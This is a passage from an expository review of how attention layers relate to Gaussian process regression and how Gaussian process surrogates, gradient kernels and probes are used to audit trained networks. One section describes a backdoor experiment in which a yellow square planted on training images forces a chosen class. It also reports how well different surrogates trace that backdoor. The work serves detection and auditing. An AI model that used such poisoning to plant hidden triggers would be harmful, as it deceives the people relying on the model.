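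Days later, the same author published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The author had associated infinite-width theory with fixed kernels, but now gave it more credit because mean-field limits allow networks to learn features. The post also credits this research with steady progress and confirmed predictions. The research's main practical success is a rule for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. In the comments, the author agreed that this rule has little to do with safety.

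In a comment on another post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the author describes becoming only "(slightly)" more positive. This change followed conversations with Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory, so it isn't an independent endorsement. The author still considers it far from established that theory can explain why ordinary training generalises, why some architectures work better than others, or which features a network will learn. In a footnote, the author names the work of Rubin and colleagues as the closest to doing so that they know of.

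Commenters then debated how much Bayesian results can reveal about ordinary training. One expected the most probable regions of the Bayesian distribution to largely determine where gradient descent ends up, but said this has not yet been established. Another argued that Bayesian inference and ordinary training differ meaningfully, and that even Bayesian networks probably don't always generalise well, especially with the scaling that leads to a fixed kernel.

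## Attention layers as regression over the context

So far, the examples in each regression have been training inputs, or inducing variables that stand in for them. In an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, the examples can instead be the prompt's earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). The regression then happens while the model runs, and each prompt is a new dataset.

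### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies each token's activations by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at a position is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√D)

D is the number of coordinates in a key. The division that makes the weights sum to 1 is called the softmax. Most layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

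In regression terms, the keys are the inputs, the values are their labels and the query is the new input. Averaging the labels, with each weighted by its input's similarity to the new input, is an old statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive its estimate as the constant c that minimises the similarity-weighted sum of ‖vᵢ − c‖², where vᵢ is the i-th value.

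The derivation requires the similarity to depend only on the distance between query and key, but attention uses their inner product. The two differ by a factor of exp(‖k‖²/2√D), which gives longer keys more weight. With D = 64, if two keys are equally far from the query and have squared lengths of 64 and 32, the longer one gets 7.4 times the weight. Scaling all queries and keys to length 1 makes the match exact. Some developers of large language models already normalise queries and keys because it stabilises training.

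### The missing inverse

Softmax attention never compares the keys with each other, so it lacks the inverse matrix with which Gaussian process regression discounts redundant examples.

Suppose keys A and B each have similarity 0.5 to the query and 0 to each other. Their values are 1 and 0, and the noise variance is 0.1. The weighted average of the values is 0.5, and the Gaussian process mean is 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.455. The table shows what happens when the prompt repeats A.

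| Copies of A | Copies of B | Weighted average | Gaussian process mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.495 |

The average moves towards A's value however often A repeats itself. The regression treats each copy as another noisy measurement at the same place, so the copies only make it surer of the function's value at A. The query is still halfway between A and B. (Frequency does count within one location. If nine tokens with key A have value 1 and a tenth has value 0, the regression predicts 0.89 for a query equal to A.)

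The softmax output also doesn't show when the query is unlike everything in the prompt. If the query's similarity to A and B were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the softmax average would still be 0.5, while the regression's prediction would be close to its prior mean of 0. Regression weights can also be negative, which softmax weights never are. For example, with the same noise, if two keys have similarity 0.8 to each other and 0.9 and 0.5 to the query, their regression weights are 1.04 and −0.30.

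### Layers that solve a regression

Wang and colleagues use regression to organise a family of layers. A designer chooses how much each earlier token counts, which functions may map keys to values, and how to fit the function. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the prompt. Faster alternatives compress the prompt into a fixed-size matrix M that maps keys linearly to values.

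Linear attention, the simplest of these, sets M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. This is the least-squares solution with the inverse left out, or equivalently one step of gradient descent from zero. DeltaNet takes one gradient step for each new token, so it changes M only as far as the current M mispredicts the new value. The Mesa layer solves the whole regression at every token. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, compute its output as

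output = G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, with G = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ and H = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties. If all the penalties equal λ, this is exactly the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel k·k′ and noise variance λ. The layer can also forget, by shrinking the contributions of older tokens to both sums, which amounts to giving those tokens a larger noise variance.

The worked example fits these layers if A is the vector (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and the query is (0.5, 0.5).

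| Layer | A and B | A, B and a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Linear attention | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeltaNet, step size 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mesa, λ = 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.476 |

Wang and colleagues tested several such layers, without trained weights, on predicting the next vector in an artificial sequence whose dynamics changed a quarter of the way through. Linear attention did worst because it ignores correlations between the coordinates of the keys, which were correlated in this sequence. Exact least squares without forgetting never recovered from the change. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new ones and got little weight. A version that fits a local line instead of a local constant did better still, but it requires too much computation for long sequences.

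### What the inverse adds in a language model

Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that mixes information between positions. Their gated linear attention model is the most useful comparison, because a Mesa layer turns into gated linear attention when its solver takes no steps. Solving the regression lowered average perplexity, a measure of next-token error, from 14.03 to 13.79. Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting to DeltaNet, reached 13.87, and an ordinary transformer did about as well as MesaNet. The models differed more on tasks that depend on the prompt:

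| Model | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples | Reasoning that needs long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 39.6% | 7.3% | 44.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5% | 8.9% | 44.8% |
| MesaNet | 41.8% | 10.1% | 45.0% |
| Transformer | 52.3% | 7.0% | 45.5% |

The inverse helps, but by much less than the 10-point gap in recall between MesaNet and the transformer. For finding a fact in the prompt, keeping every key matters more than solving the regression. Even a transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens scored 40.8% on recall, nearly as much as MesaNet.

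Solving the regression also takes more computation. The models used 30 steps of an iterative solver per token. Stopping early when the solution was good enough cut the average to about nine steps with no loss of accuracy. In most layers, only one or two heads had regressions that became harder to solve as the text got longer.

*Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a successor, is designed to recover some of the flexibility of softmax attention with a fixed-size memory. For each output coordinate, the layer selects among several linear regressions according to the current input and how well each regression has just predicted. It imitated a softmax head better than DeltaNet did at every memory size tested, and it narrowed the gap to softmax attention in language modelling. The experiments also include hybrid models with one softmax layer after every three recurrent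 layers, which is a sensible response to the recall results.

### Attention as a sparse Gaussian process

*Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Chen and Li, 2023) makes the link to Gaussian processes exact without adding a matrix inverse to the forward pass. Chen and Li replace the softmax with a kernel, making the output Σᵢ k(q, kᵢ)vᵢ, and treat the keys as the locations of inducing variables. The output is then the posterior mean of a sparse Gaussian process if v is identified with K_uu⁻¹m, as Dutordoir and colleagues did for fully connected layers.

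The drawback is that the values are no longer labels. In the example with two nearly identical copies of A, each copy has value 1, but the kernel-weighted values at A sum to about 2, so the corresponding Gaussian process has a mean of about 2 there. The algebra is correct, but a researcher who treated the values as observations would misinterpret the layer.

Ordinary attention computes no variance, so Chen and Li add a trained one. Because a separate covariance for every prompt would need too much memory, they compute the variance from a small set of global keys that all inputs share. Within a layer, the variance therefore measures how well the global keys, rather than the rest of the prompt, cover a token's query.

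*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the full regression into the attention layer. The layer treats values as noisy labels, includes an inverse over the keys and computes a variance for every token. It approximates the kernel with random waves, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to sequence length. The table compares small transformers on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the corrupted images have noise, blur and similar damage at the highest of five levels.

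| Attention layer | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.5% | 6.5% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Chen and Li | 66.5% | 2.5% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| Mahfoozi and colleagues | 75.9% | 4.6% | 51.4% | 16.0% |

A 16-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still large, so these error bars only partly correct overconfidence on damaged images. Mahfoozi and colleagues also added noise to 12 of the 256 patches of a bird photograph. The variance rose around those patches, whether they lay on the bird or in the background, and the model still predicted a bird. The variance therefore showed where the input was unusual, but not whether those patches mattered to the answer.

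An auditor could not get these error bars for an existing transformer, because both methods train a new model with different layers. A Mesa layer comes closer to providing them, since its solver already computes (H + Λ)⁻¹q, and the inner product of this vector with q is the posterior variance up to scale. Experiments would have to show whether this variance is well calibrated in a trained MesaNet.

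### Whether the kernel has to be symmetric

A covariance is symmetric, but attention between tokens usually isn't. Separate query and key matrices let a pronoun attend strongly to the noun it refers to without the noun attending strongly to the pronoun. Chen and Li make the two matrices equal to get a symmetric kernel. According to *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026), this restriction can limit what the layer represents. *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the asymmetry by combining two Gaussian processes.

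Experiments do not show that requiring queries and keys to be the same consistently reduces accuracy. Mahfoozi and colleagues tested a second version of their layer that allows them to differ. It was clearly more accurate than the first version on one of three text datasets, about equal on another, and less accurate on the third and on all three image datasets.

The objection also depends on whether the kernel compares tokens or their query and key vectors. The function exp(q·k/√D) is a valid symmetric kernel between points in the space of keys. With separate query and key matrices, each token has two points in that space, one as a query and one as a key. Regression from the keys to the query is then legitimate, but a high weight means that one token's query lies near the other's key, not that the two tokens are alike, and training determines both positions.

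### Infinitely many heads

Attention also has a Gaussian process limit, like the random networks described earlier. The regression in that limit is still over the training set, not the prompt. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) shows that reaching the limit requires many heads, and that widening a single head is not enough.

A head's attention weights form a table with one entry per pair of tokens. Widening the head doesn't enlarge this table, so the randomness in the weights doesn't average out. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with independent values of variance 1. A random head's output has variance 0.1 if it spreads its weight evenly over the tokens, and variance 1 if it puts all its weight on one. Across random heads, the output is therefore a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, which is not itself Gaussian. Adding up many independent heads makes the total approximately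 Gaussian, by the central limit theorem.

Yang's theorem covers a single attention head when q·k is divided by D instead of √D. But if queries and keys have independent random weights, this scaling makes every score tend to zero as D grows, and the layer becomes average pooling.

Hron and colleagues found no formula for the many-head kernel with a softmax, so they replaced the softmax with simpler functions. Their best kernel classified 80.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 77.9% for global average pooling and 80.4% for pooling over small regions. An attention kernel classified 86.1% of film reviews correctly, only 1.1 points more than linear regression on the average word vector. The kernel is fixed before training, so none of these models has a head that learned where to find information.

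*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) adds an account of learning, using a Bayesian theory. Its objective resembles a deep kernel machine's, but it weights the previous layer's kernel by attention and adds a term that favours attention between positions with similar contents.

### Whether trained transformers regress in context

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. One explanation is that the layers carry out a regression on those examples. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove that they could. Starting from a prediction u of zero everywhere, each attention layer in their construction applies the update

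u(x) ← (1 − ησ²)u(x) + η Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − u(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the label of example i and η is a step size. The sum is attention without the softmax, applied to the remaining errors. In the example with one copy each of A and B and η = 0.5, the prediction after successive layers is 0.25, 0.363, 0.413 and 0.436, on its way to 0.455. The same update with kernel values in place of labels gives the variance, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

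No single layer therefore needs to contain the inverse, and a researcher who examined one layer would see only a correction to an unfinished answer. The construction also explains why a transformer can fail on larger datasets. With four copies of A, a step size of 0.5 is too large, and each layer increases the error. Kang and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic regression problems and found that those without normalised attention failed on datasets larger than those used in training, while those with it remained stable.

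On real house prices, a trained transformer's predictions and error bars closely matched those of an exact Gaussian process, except in areas with no observations nearby. TabPFN, a series of transformers of this type already in practical use, makes predictions from tables of data. It became more accurate when its developers increased the depth from 12 layers to 18 or 24, just as an iterative solver becomes more accurate with more steps.

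None of this establishes that the trained networks run the algorithm. The training objective is lowest when the network outputs the correct Bayesian prediction, so the outputs of any network that trains well on Gaussian process data will resemble those of Gaussian process regression, whatever the network computes internally. The networks' failures are better evidence of what they compute. Exact regression would handle any number of examples and return to its prior far from the data, but the trained networks' errors grew with the number of examples, and the house-price model deviated from exact regression where data were missing. At best, the networks approximate the regression over the range they trained on.

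Theorems that equate attention exactly with regression hold only under narrow conditions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves that linear attention performs kernel regression on the prompt if only the readout is trained. If the attention matrices are also trained, the result requires the linearised regime of the neural tangent kernel.

Language models are further from these settings, because text does not arrive as labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a song in which "Hakuna" is followed by "Matata". When "Hakuna" appears again, the model can predict "Matata" by finding the earlier occurrence. Researchers have found attention heads that do this, known as induction heads, in trained language models. A weighted average performs this lookup well without an inverse, but an earlier layer must first put information about "Hakuna" into the key at "Matata". Wang and colleagues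 report that purely recurrent language models get much worse without a component that mixes neighbouring tokens before the keys are formed. Much of the computation therefore goes into building the dataset on which the attention layer operates.

### Reading the weights

Attention gives an interpreter a short list of examples, the tokens in a prompt that anyone can read, whereas the weights in the regressions over training data refer to a million images. For one softmax head, the attention weights can also be used to calculate exactly how removing a token from the average changes the output. If the token has weight w and value v, the output changes from f to (f − wv)/(1 − w). With two copies of A, each has weight 1/3, and removing one changes the output from 0.667 to 0.5.

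That calculation holds the other keys and values fixed. Deleting a word from the prompt would also change them in later layers, because after the first attention layer each position contains information from other tokens. A large weight on "Matata" may therefore reflect what an earlier head copied there from "Hakuna". A large weight can also have little effect if the value is close to zero. Duplicates split the weight, so each copy can look unimportant even when together they determine the answer.

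The Mesa layer also has weights on tokens, but an auditor would have to save the keys to calculate them. Each weight depends on all the keys through the inverse. A negative weight means that the layer subtracts the token's value to correct for its overlap with other tokens. The auditor does know exactly which regression the head solves, because the designers built it into the layer, but the learned keys still need explaining.

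## Gaussian processes fitted to a finished network

Most of the results so far apply only to networks with special properties, such as great width or a purpose-built layer. For an ordinary trained network, an auditor can instead fit a Gaussian process that imitates the network, called a surrogate, and examine that. The surrogate has to agree with the network on the inputs that matter to the audit, but it doesn't have to be equivalent to it.

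Surrogates are attractive because each prediction is a sum of contributions from training examples. Suppose two unrelated training points have labels 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new input has similarity 0.9 to the first point and 0.3 to the second. The first point contributes 0.9 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.72 and the second contributes 0.3 × (−1) / 1.25 = −0.24, so the prediction is 0.48.

Removing the first point here lowers the prediction by exactly its contribution, but only because the points are unrelated. With two copies of the first point, each copy contributes 0.40 and the prediction is 0.56. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.08, because the other copy takes over most of its weight. An example's contribution to the sum can therefore differ from the effect of removing that example. In a network the two can differ even more, since retraining without an example can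 also change the kernel.

### Replacing part of a network

*GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks* (Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray, 2021) presents a software tool that replaces a chosen part of a network with Gaussian processes, one for each output of that part. The part can be a whole classifier or a module inside it, such as one that selects which regions of an image the classifier uses.

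GPEX uses a second neural network to turn each image into a vector, and measures the similarity of two images by the inner product of their vectors. Training images serve as inducing points, labelled with the original network's outputs rather than their true classes. The regression therefore predicts the original network's output on a new image from its outputs on training images.

The original network stays fixed while GPEX trains the second one. For each output, the loss is roughly

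(GP mean − network output)² / GP variance + log(GP variance)

The first term penalises disagreement, but less where the Gaussian process is uncertain. The second term stops the surrogate from lowering its loss by being uncertain everywhere.

GPEX trains on blends of two images, αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with α drawn at random between −1 and 2. If it compared the two models on the training images instead, they would match almost regardless of the kernel, because those images are also the inducing points.

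Akbarnejad and colleagues use the whole training set as inducing points. When they tried smaller random subsets of CIFAR-10, the match was worse and depended heavily on which images they drew. They explain that the posterior mean can change only when inducing points move, so a Gaussian process with few points is not flexible enough. Inverting a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns in every training step would normally take too much computation, but each image's list has only 20 numbers, so they can do the calculation with a 20 × 20 matrix.

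The short lists suggest a different reason for needing many images. With an inner-product kernel, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers. The second network supplies the flexibility, and the inducing points only set the 20 weights. A few dozen well-chosen images might be enough for that, which fits the group's remark that careful selection could reduce the number needed.

### Agreement without a shared mechanism

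On unseen test images, the outputs of the Gaussian processes and the networks had correlations close to 1, except on a set of 2,000 photographs of dogs and wolves, where they were lower. GPEX also closely matched a network that predicts gene expression, as well as the attention modules of three image classifiers. The table compares the accuracy of the four main classifiers with that of the Gaussian processes fitted to them.

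| Dataset | Network | Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56% | 99.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43% | 92.26% |
| Colon tissue under the microscope | 96.80% | 93.60% |
| Dogs and wolves | 80.50% | 78.75% |

A surrogate can correlate highly with a network and still differ from it in important ways. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate makes about 1.7 times as many errors as the network, so it must give a different answer on at least 3% of the test images. According to Akbarnejad and colleagues, most disagreements occur when several outputs are nearly tied or all are close to zero. The surrogate is least reliable in these borderline cases, which an auditor is likely to care about.

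Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work in the same way. For addition modulo 5, a fixed-kernel regression trained on all 25 pairs gives the right answer for every input, and so does a network that adds by rotating around a circle. Tracing the regression's answer for 3 + 4 back to the stored pair (3, 4) would not reveal that the network uses rotation.

GPEX gives particular reason for doubt because its kernel is itself a large neural network. For the 18-layer ResNet classifiers, the kernel network was a 50-layer ResNet. A network of that size can learn to imitate a smaller one by different means, with the Gaussian process as a final linear step. GPEX also matched networks without a wide layer and networks partway through training, and Akbarnejad and colleagues conclude that the conditions in the theory are stricter than necessary. But because GPEX can imitate networks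 whether or not they resemble a Gaussian process, its matches are not evidence that any of them does.

The error bars have a related problem. GPEX scales each list to length 1 before a last step that can only shorten it, so no image can lie far from the data as it could with a distance-based kernel. If 50,000 inducing images covered the 20 dimensions evenly, with noise variance 0.25, the posterior variance would be at most about 0.0001 for any image, including random noise. Akbarnejad and colleagues leave open whether the variance is related to the network's mistakes.

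### Nearest images and heatmaps

To explain a prediction, GPEX shows the ten training images most similar to the test image. Heatmaps mark the regions that account for each similarity. These heatmaps are easy to compute because the similarity is proportional to a sum over all pairs of positions in the two images, so it can be divided among the positions.

The heatmaps were most revealing for dogs and wolves. In one photograph of a dog, a pink object beside the dog's leg contributed most. In the matching training images, the highlighted regions included a baby, collars, a costume and a human finger. People and household objects often appear in photographs of dogs and rarely in photographs of wolves, so a classifier trained on 1,600 images could score well by detecting them. The conference slides for *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) describe this kind of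 focus as "counter-intuitive if not faulty", despite the good predictions.

The tissue images gave mixed results. For fat tissue, the heatmaps highlighted the mesh of cell membranes that a pathologist described. In other cases they highlighted cell nuclei, although a pathologist would classify the image differently. One misclassified image had white holes left by sample preparation, which the surrogate matched to the natural openings of glands.

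These are good hypotheses about the network, but the heatmaps come from the surrogate's kernel. The surrogate might predict the network's output from the pink object while the network relies on the dog's face, since both clues usually indicate the same answer. An auditor could test this by erasing the object from the photograph and rerunning the original network.

Akbarnejad and colleagues also tested whether the nearest images help repair a network. They took the cars and horses from CIFAR-10, flipped 45% of the training labels and trained a classifier. For each test image that the classifier got wrong, they looked up the most similar training image and corrected its label if necessary. After about 4,000 checks, a retrained classifier was close to 90% accurate. Reaching that accuracy took about 7,000 checks with two older methods, representer points and influence functions. Influence functions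 found wrong labels faster, but correcting the ones that GPEX found improved accuracy sooner.

This evidence is useful because it involves actual retraining, but it shows the effect of correcting thousands of labels together, not whether the ten images listed beside a particular prediction caused it. GPEX has also been hard to scale. On ImageNet, with more than a million inducing images, the surrogate failed to match the network within two to three days of training.

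### Kernels learned from families of networks

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, use kernels that people can read. They compute similarity with a standard formula that has a few settings, rather than with another network. They train many networks of the same design, collect the networks' predictions, and find the settings that make those predictions most probable under a Gaussian process. The result describes what the networks have in common rather than the peculiarities of any one.

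One of their formulas, the Matérn kernel, has a separate length scale for each input variable. The function changes quickly with a variable whose length scale is short and hardly at all with one whose length scale is long. An auditor could compare the length scales fitted to the networks' predictions with those fitted to the training data. If the networks respond strongly to a variable that matters little in the data, they have probably fitted noise.

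Li and colleagues used this comparison to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Across 17 regression datasets, the gap was smaller where the two sets of length scales were more alike, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.87 depending on the type of network. This mainly shows which datasets are hard. Choosing a network for a particular dataset requires comparing designs on that dataset, and the results for those comparisons were weaker. Across 32 designs, the rank correlation ranged from −0.84 on a dataset about songs to +0.54 on one about proteins. It was clearly negative, as expected, on five of seven datasets.

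Li and colleagues also used retraining to test whether the surrogate could identify influential examples. They used the same leave-one-out regression as Ben-David and Ringel, and treated a point as influential if its label was improbable given all the others. They removed points, retrained ten networks and measured how much the networks' predictions at those points changed. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.54 to 0.70, depending on a small constant added to the kernel matrix. The surrogate overestimated the influence of points at the edge of the data.

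So the regression gives a fair indication of what retraining would do, with a small fraction of the computation. But the target was a curve with a single input variable, and the test measured how removing a training point changes the prediction at that point. An auditor usually wants to know which examples are responsible for a prediction at a different point. All the experiments used feed-forward networks on regression tasks.

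### A kernel from the network's own gradients

The neural tangent kernel of a trained network is more closely tied to the network's internals than either approach, because it is computed from the network's own gradients. For ordinary networks, theory does not guarantee that regression with this kernel reproduces the network's predictions, so the match has to be measured.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers and for BERT-base, an older language model. They combined the gradients for all output classes into a single similarity, scaled so that each input has similarity 1 with itself. They trained a linear classifier on each input's similarities to the training examples. The result is a kernel model rather than a full Gaussian process, because it has no variance and learns its weights by minimising the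 usual classification loss. Its output is still a sum of contributions from training examples.

The measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct class. A value of 0.78 means that, for about 89% of pairs of test inputs, the models agree on which input's correct class has the higher probability.

| Network and task | Network accuracy | Surrogate's difference in accuracy | Rank correlation |
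|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, two classes | 99.6% | +0.03 points | 0.71 |
| Convolutional, clothing, two classes | 98.0% | −2.2 points | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | −0.3 points | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | −0.4 points | 0.70 |
| BERT-base, grammatical acceptability | 83.4% | −0.1 points | 0.78 |

The first two rows show why accuracy is a poor measure of agreement. The surrogate that almost exactly matched its network's accuracy had one of the lowest correlations, and the surrogate with the highest correlation was 2.2 points less accurate than its network. Earlier studies often checked only accuracy.

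Different measures of agreement can also favour different surrogates. In a comparison of several kernels on BERT-base, the gradient kernel had a rank correlation of 0.81, while a kernel built from the last layer's activations had 0.52. But the last-layer surrogate was more likely to make the same mistakes as the network, with a coincidence rate of 0.91 against 0.67 for the gradient kernel. An auditor who wants to explain errors might therefore prefer the last-layer surrogate despite its lower rank correlation.

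Computing the full gradient kernel took 389 hours for ResNet-18 and 1,200 hours for BERT-base. Compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers with a random projection cut this to about 67 minutes for ResNet-18 and 22 minutes for BERT-base and lowered the rank correlation only slightly.

### Images with a hidden trigger

Engel and colleagues also tested agreement on unusual inputs, using a network with a backdoor. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one chosen class. The trained network then assigned that class to test images with the square. In the table, accuracy on images with the square is the share assigned to the chosen class.

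| Kernel | Rank correlation, clean images | Rank correlation, with square | Accuracy difference, clean images | Accuracy difference, with square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, all classes | 0.64 | 0.57 | +0.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Gradients, summed and compressed | 0.55 | 0.67 | +0.1 points | −1.3 points |
| Several layers' activations | 0.43 | 0.26 | −2.7 points | −14.0 points |
| Last layer's activations | 0.55 | 0.45 | −3.5 points | −81.3 points |

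The second and fourth surrogates have the same rank correlation on clean images. When the images contain the square, the second still follows the network, but the fourth, the last-layer surrogate, mostly fails to reproduce the backdoor. An auditor who had compared the two only on clean images would have had little warning of this failure.

The cause of the behaviour is also known in this experiment, because the network could have learned the backdoor only from the altered images. Engel and colleagues flagged a test image if at least three of the five training images most similar to it had the square. With the gradient kernels, this caught nearly every test image with the square and raised almost no false alarms. With the last-layer kernel, fewer than 2% of the flagged images had the square.

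This is strong evidence that the gradient kernel can trace a prediction to the data responsible for it. But the test relied on knowing which training images had been altered. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice that the listed images all contain a yellow square, and a subtler trigger would be harder to spot.

Ordinary predictions are harder to trace. Engel and colleagues never saw a small number of training images dominate a prediction. Suppose 5,000 images of dogs contribute an average of 0.002 each to the score for "dog", for a total of 10. Even if the top ten contribute 0.01 each, they supply only 1% of the score, and removing them would probably change little. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing only the top images can mislead, and the same concern applies to GPEX's lists of ten.

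They attribute the even spread to how they scale the kernel, since contributions without this scaling had a different distribution. If they are right, the analyst's choice of scaling, and not just the network, affects whether a prediction seems to depend on a few examples or on thousands.

### Searching the kernel for learned features

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses the same kind of kernel without fitting a surrogate. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix for N inputs assigns a number to every input. Lin proposes that the leading eigenvectors correspond to features the network has learned. A new input's score on an eigenvector is the sum of its similarities to the N original inputs, weighted by the eigenvector's numbers. If the proposal is right, it would connect the two meanings of "feature" that *Alternating Gradient Flows* distinguishes: a change in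 the tangent kernel and a component that people can interpret.

Modular addition provides a test with known answers. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. The largest eigenvalues of its kernel fell into two distinct blocks of 56 each, and the rest were much smaller. The eigenvectors in the first block matched the waves in a and b separately, and those in the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b. The second block's overlap with the a + b waves was 26.5 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

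Only the second block reflects learning. The first was already present before training, because part of the kernel is zero unless two inputs share a number in the same position. The second block's overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and grew fastest around the time test accuracy began to rise. This agrees with the finding that the fixed kernel contains no information about sums. An auditor should therefore compare the trained kernel with the one at initialisation before calling an eigenvector a learned feature.

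In a small transformer that used two frequencies, the leading eigenvectors of the kernels for separate layers likewise matched the waves at those frequencies, with overlaps of at least 3.86 out of 4. These scores compare groups of eigenvectors with groups of waves. A single eigenvector may mix several waves, so someone who did not know the algorithm would still have to work out what the group represents.

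Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, using 1,024 excerpts from simple children's stories. Each excerpt was labelled by the grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next. For each of 18 layers, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors and, for comparison, the 25 leading principal components of the activations. Lin used half of the excerpts to pick the eigenvector or component that best matched each property, and the other half to test the match. The score is the probability that an excerpt with the property ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

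| Property of the predicted word | Kernel eigenvectors | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of 14 properties, usually by a small margin. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of properties. The kernel uses gradients of the model's output, so it should be good at grouping excerpts by the word the model is about to predict. Properties of the text that do not directly affect the next word would be a harder test.

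Lin stresses that the results are correlational. Nobody has yet shown that changing the model along one of these eigenvectors would change its grammar. Gemma-3-270M is the largest language model tested in this section, and it is tiny by current standards. The method doesn't need to store the full kernel, which would help with larger models, but finding k eigenvectors still takes about 2k gradient passes over the data.

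### Probes that report their own uncertainty

An auditor may only want to know whether a layer represents a particular concept. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the layer's activations. If the probe gives a probability of 0.5, either it was trained on too few examples or the layer does not clearly separate inputs with the concept from those without it.

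*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases by replacing the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers. It uses a Gaussian process on the activations, with a kernel based on the angle between each pair of activations. Each labelled example changes the distribution of the concept's probability at nearby activations.

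With the probe's usual settings, the probability at any activation starts with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. A positive example adds 5 to the first parameter, and a negative example adds 5 to the second. One example of each at the same activation gives approximately Beta(5.1, 5.1), which is concentrated around 0.5.

| | Average probability | Standard deviation | Expected ambiguity (maximum 0.69) |
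|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| One positive and one negative | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

An ordinary probe would output 0.5 in both cases. The Gaussian process probe shows that more examples are needed in the first case, but that more of the same kind would not help in the second.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, although everyone knows both words. Their probe of an image model gave "fruit" a probability of 57%, with high confidence and high ambiguity. They also invented a concept, "blicket", with an olive in a martini glass as an example. The probe gave a 91% probability that an olive on a tree was a blicket, but with low confidence, because the example left open whether the word applied only to cocktails.

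A controlled test used computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with half of the positive labels changed to negative so that the correct probability was 0.5. The Gaussian process probe settled around 0.5 with high confidence as examples accumulated. An ensemble of 100 linear probes gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. When the labels were clean, the Gaussian process probe was about as accurate as a linear probe, and both needed only about ten examples for colour concepts.

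The probe can also flag inputs that are unlike the examples it was fitted to. It distinguished photographs from random noise about as well as the best of several specialised methods. But random noise is an easy case, and an auditor would need to know how the probe responds to something like a normal photograph with a small yellow square.

Unlike a surrogate, a probe is not meant to reproduce the network's predictions, so a poor match elsewhere does not undermine it. However, its uncertainty is about the concept rather than the network's answer. High ambiguity can mean that the concept is vague, as with fruit, or that the concept is clear to people but the layer gives nearly the same activations to inputs that fit it and inputs that don't.

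A probe also can't show that the network uses the information it represents. One of Wang and colleagues' networks had learned only to classify shapes and sizes, but probes could read colours from it very well. Colour was the only clue that separated an object from its background, which would explain why the network represented it. To confirm that the network used colour this way, an auditor would have to alter the colour information in the activations and see whether the network still recognised the shapes.

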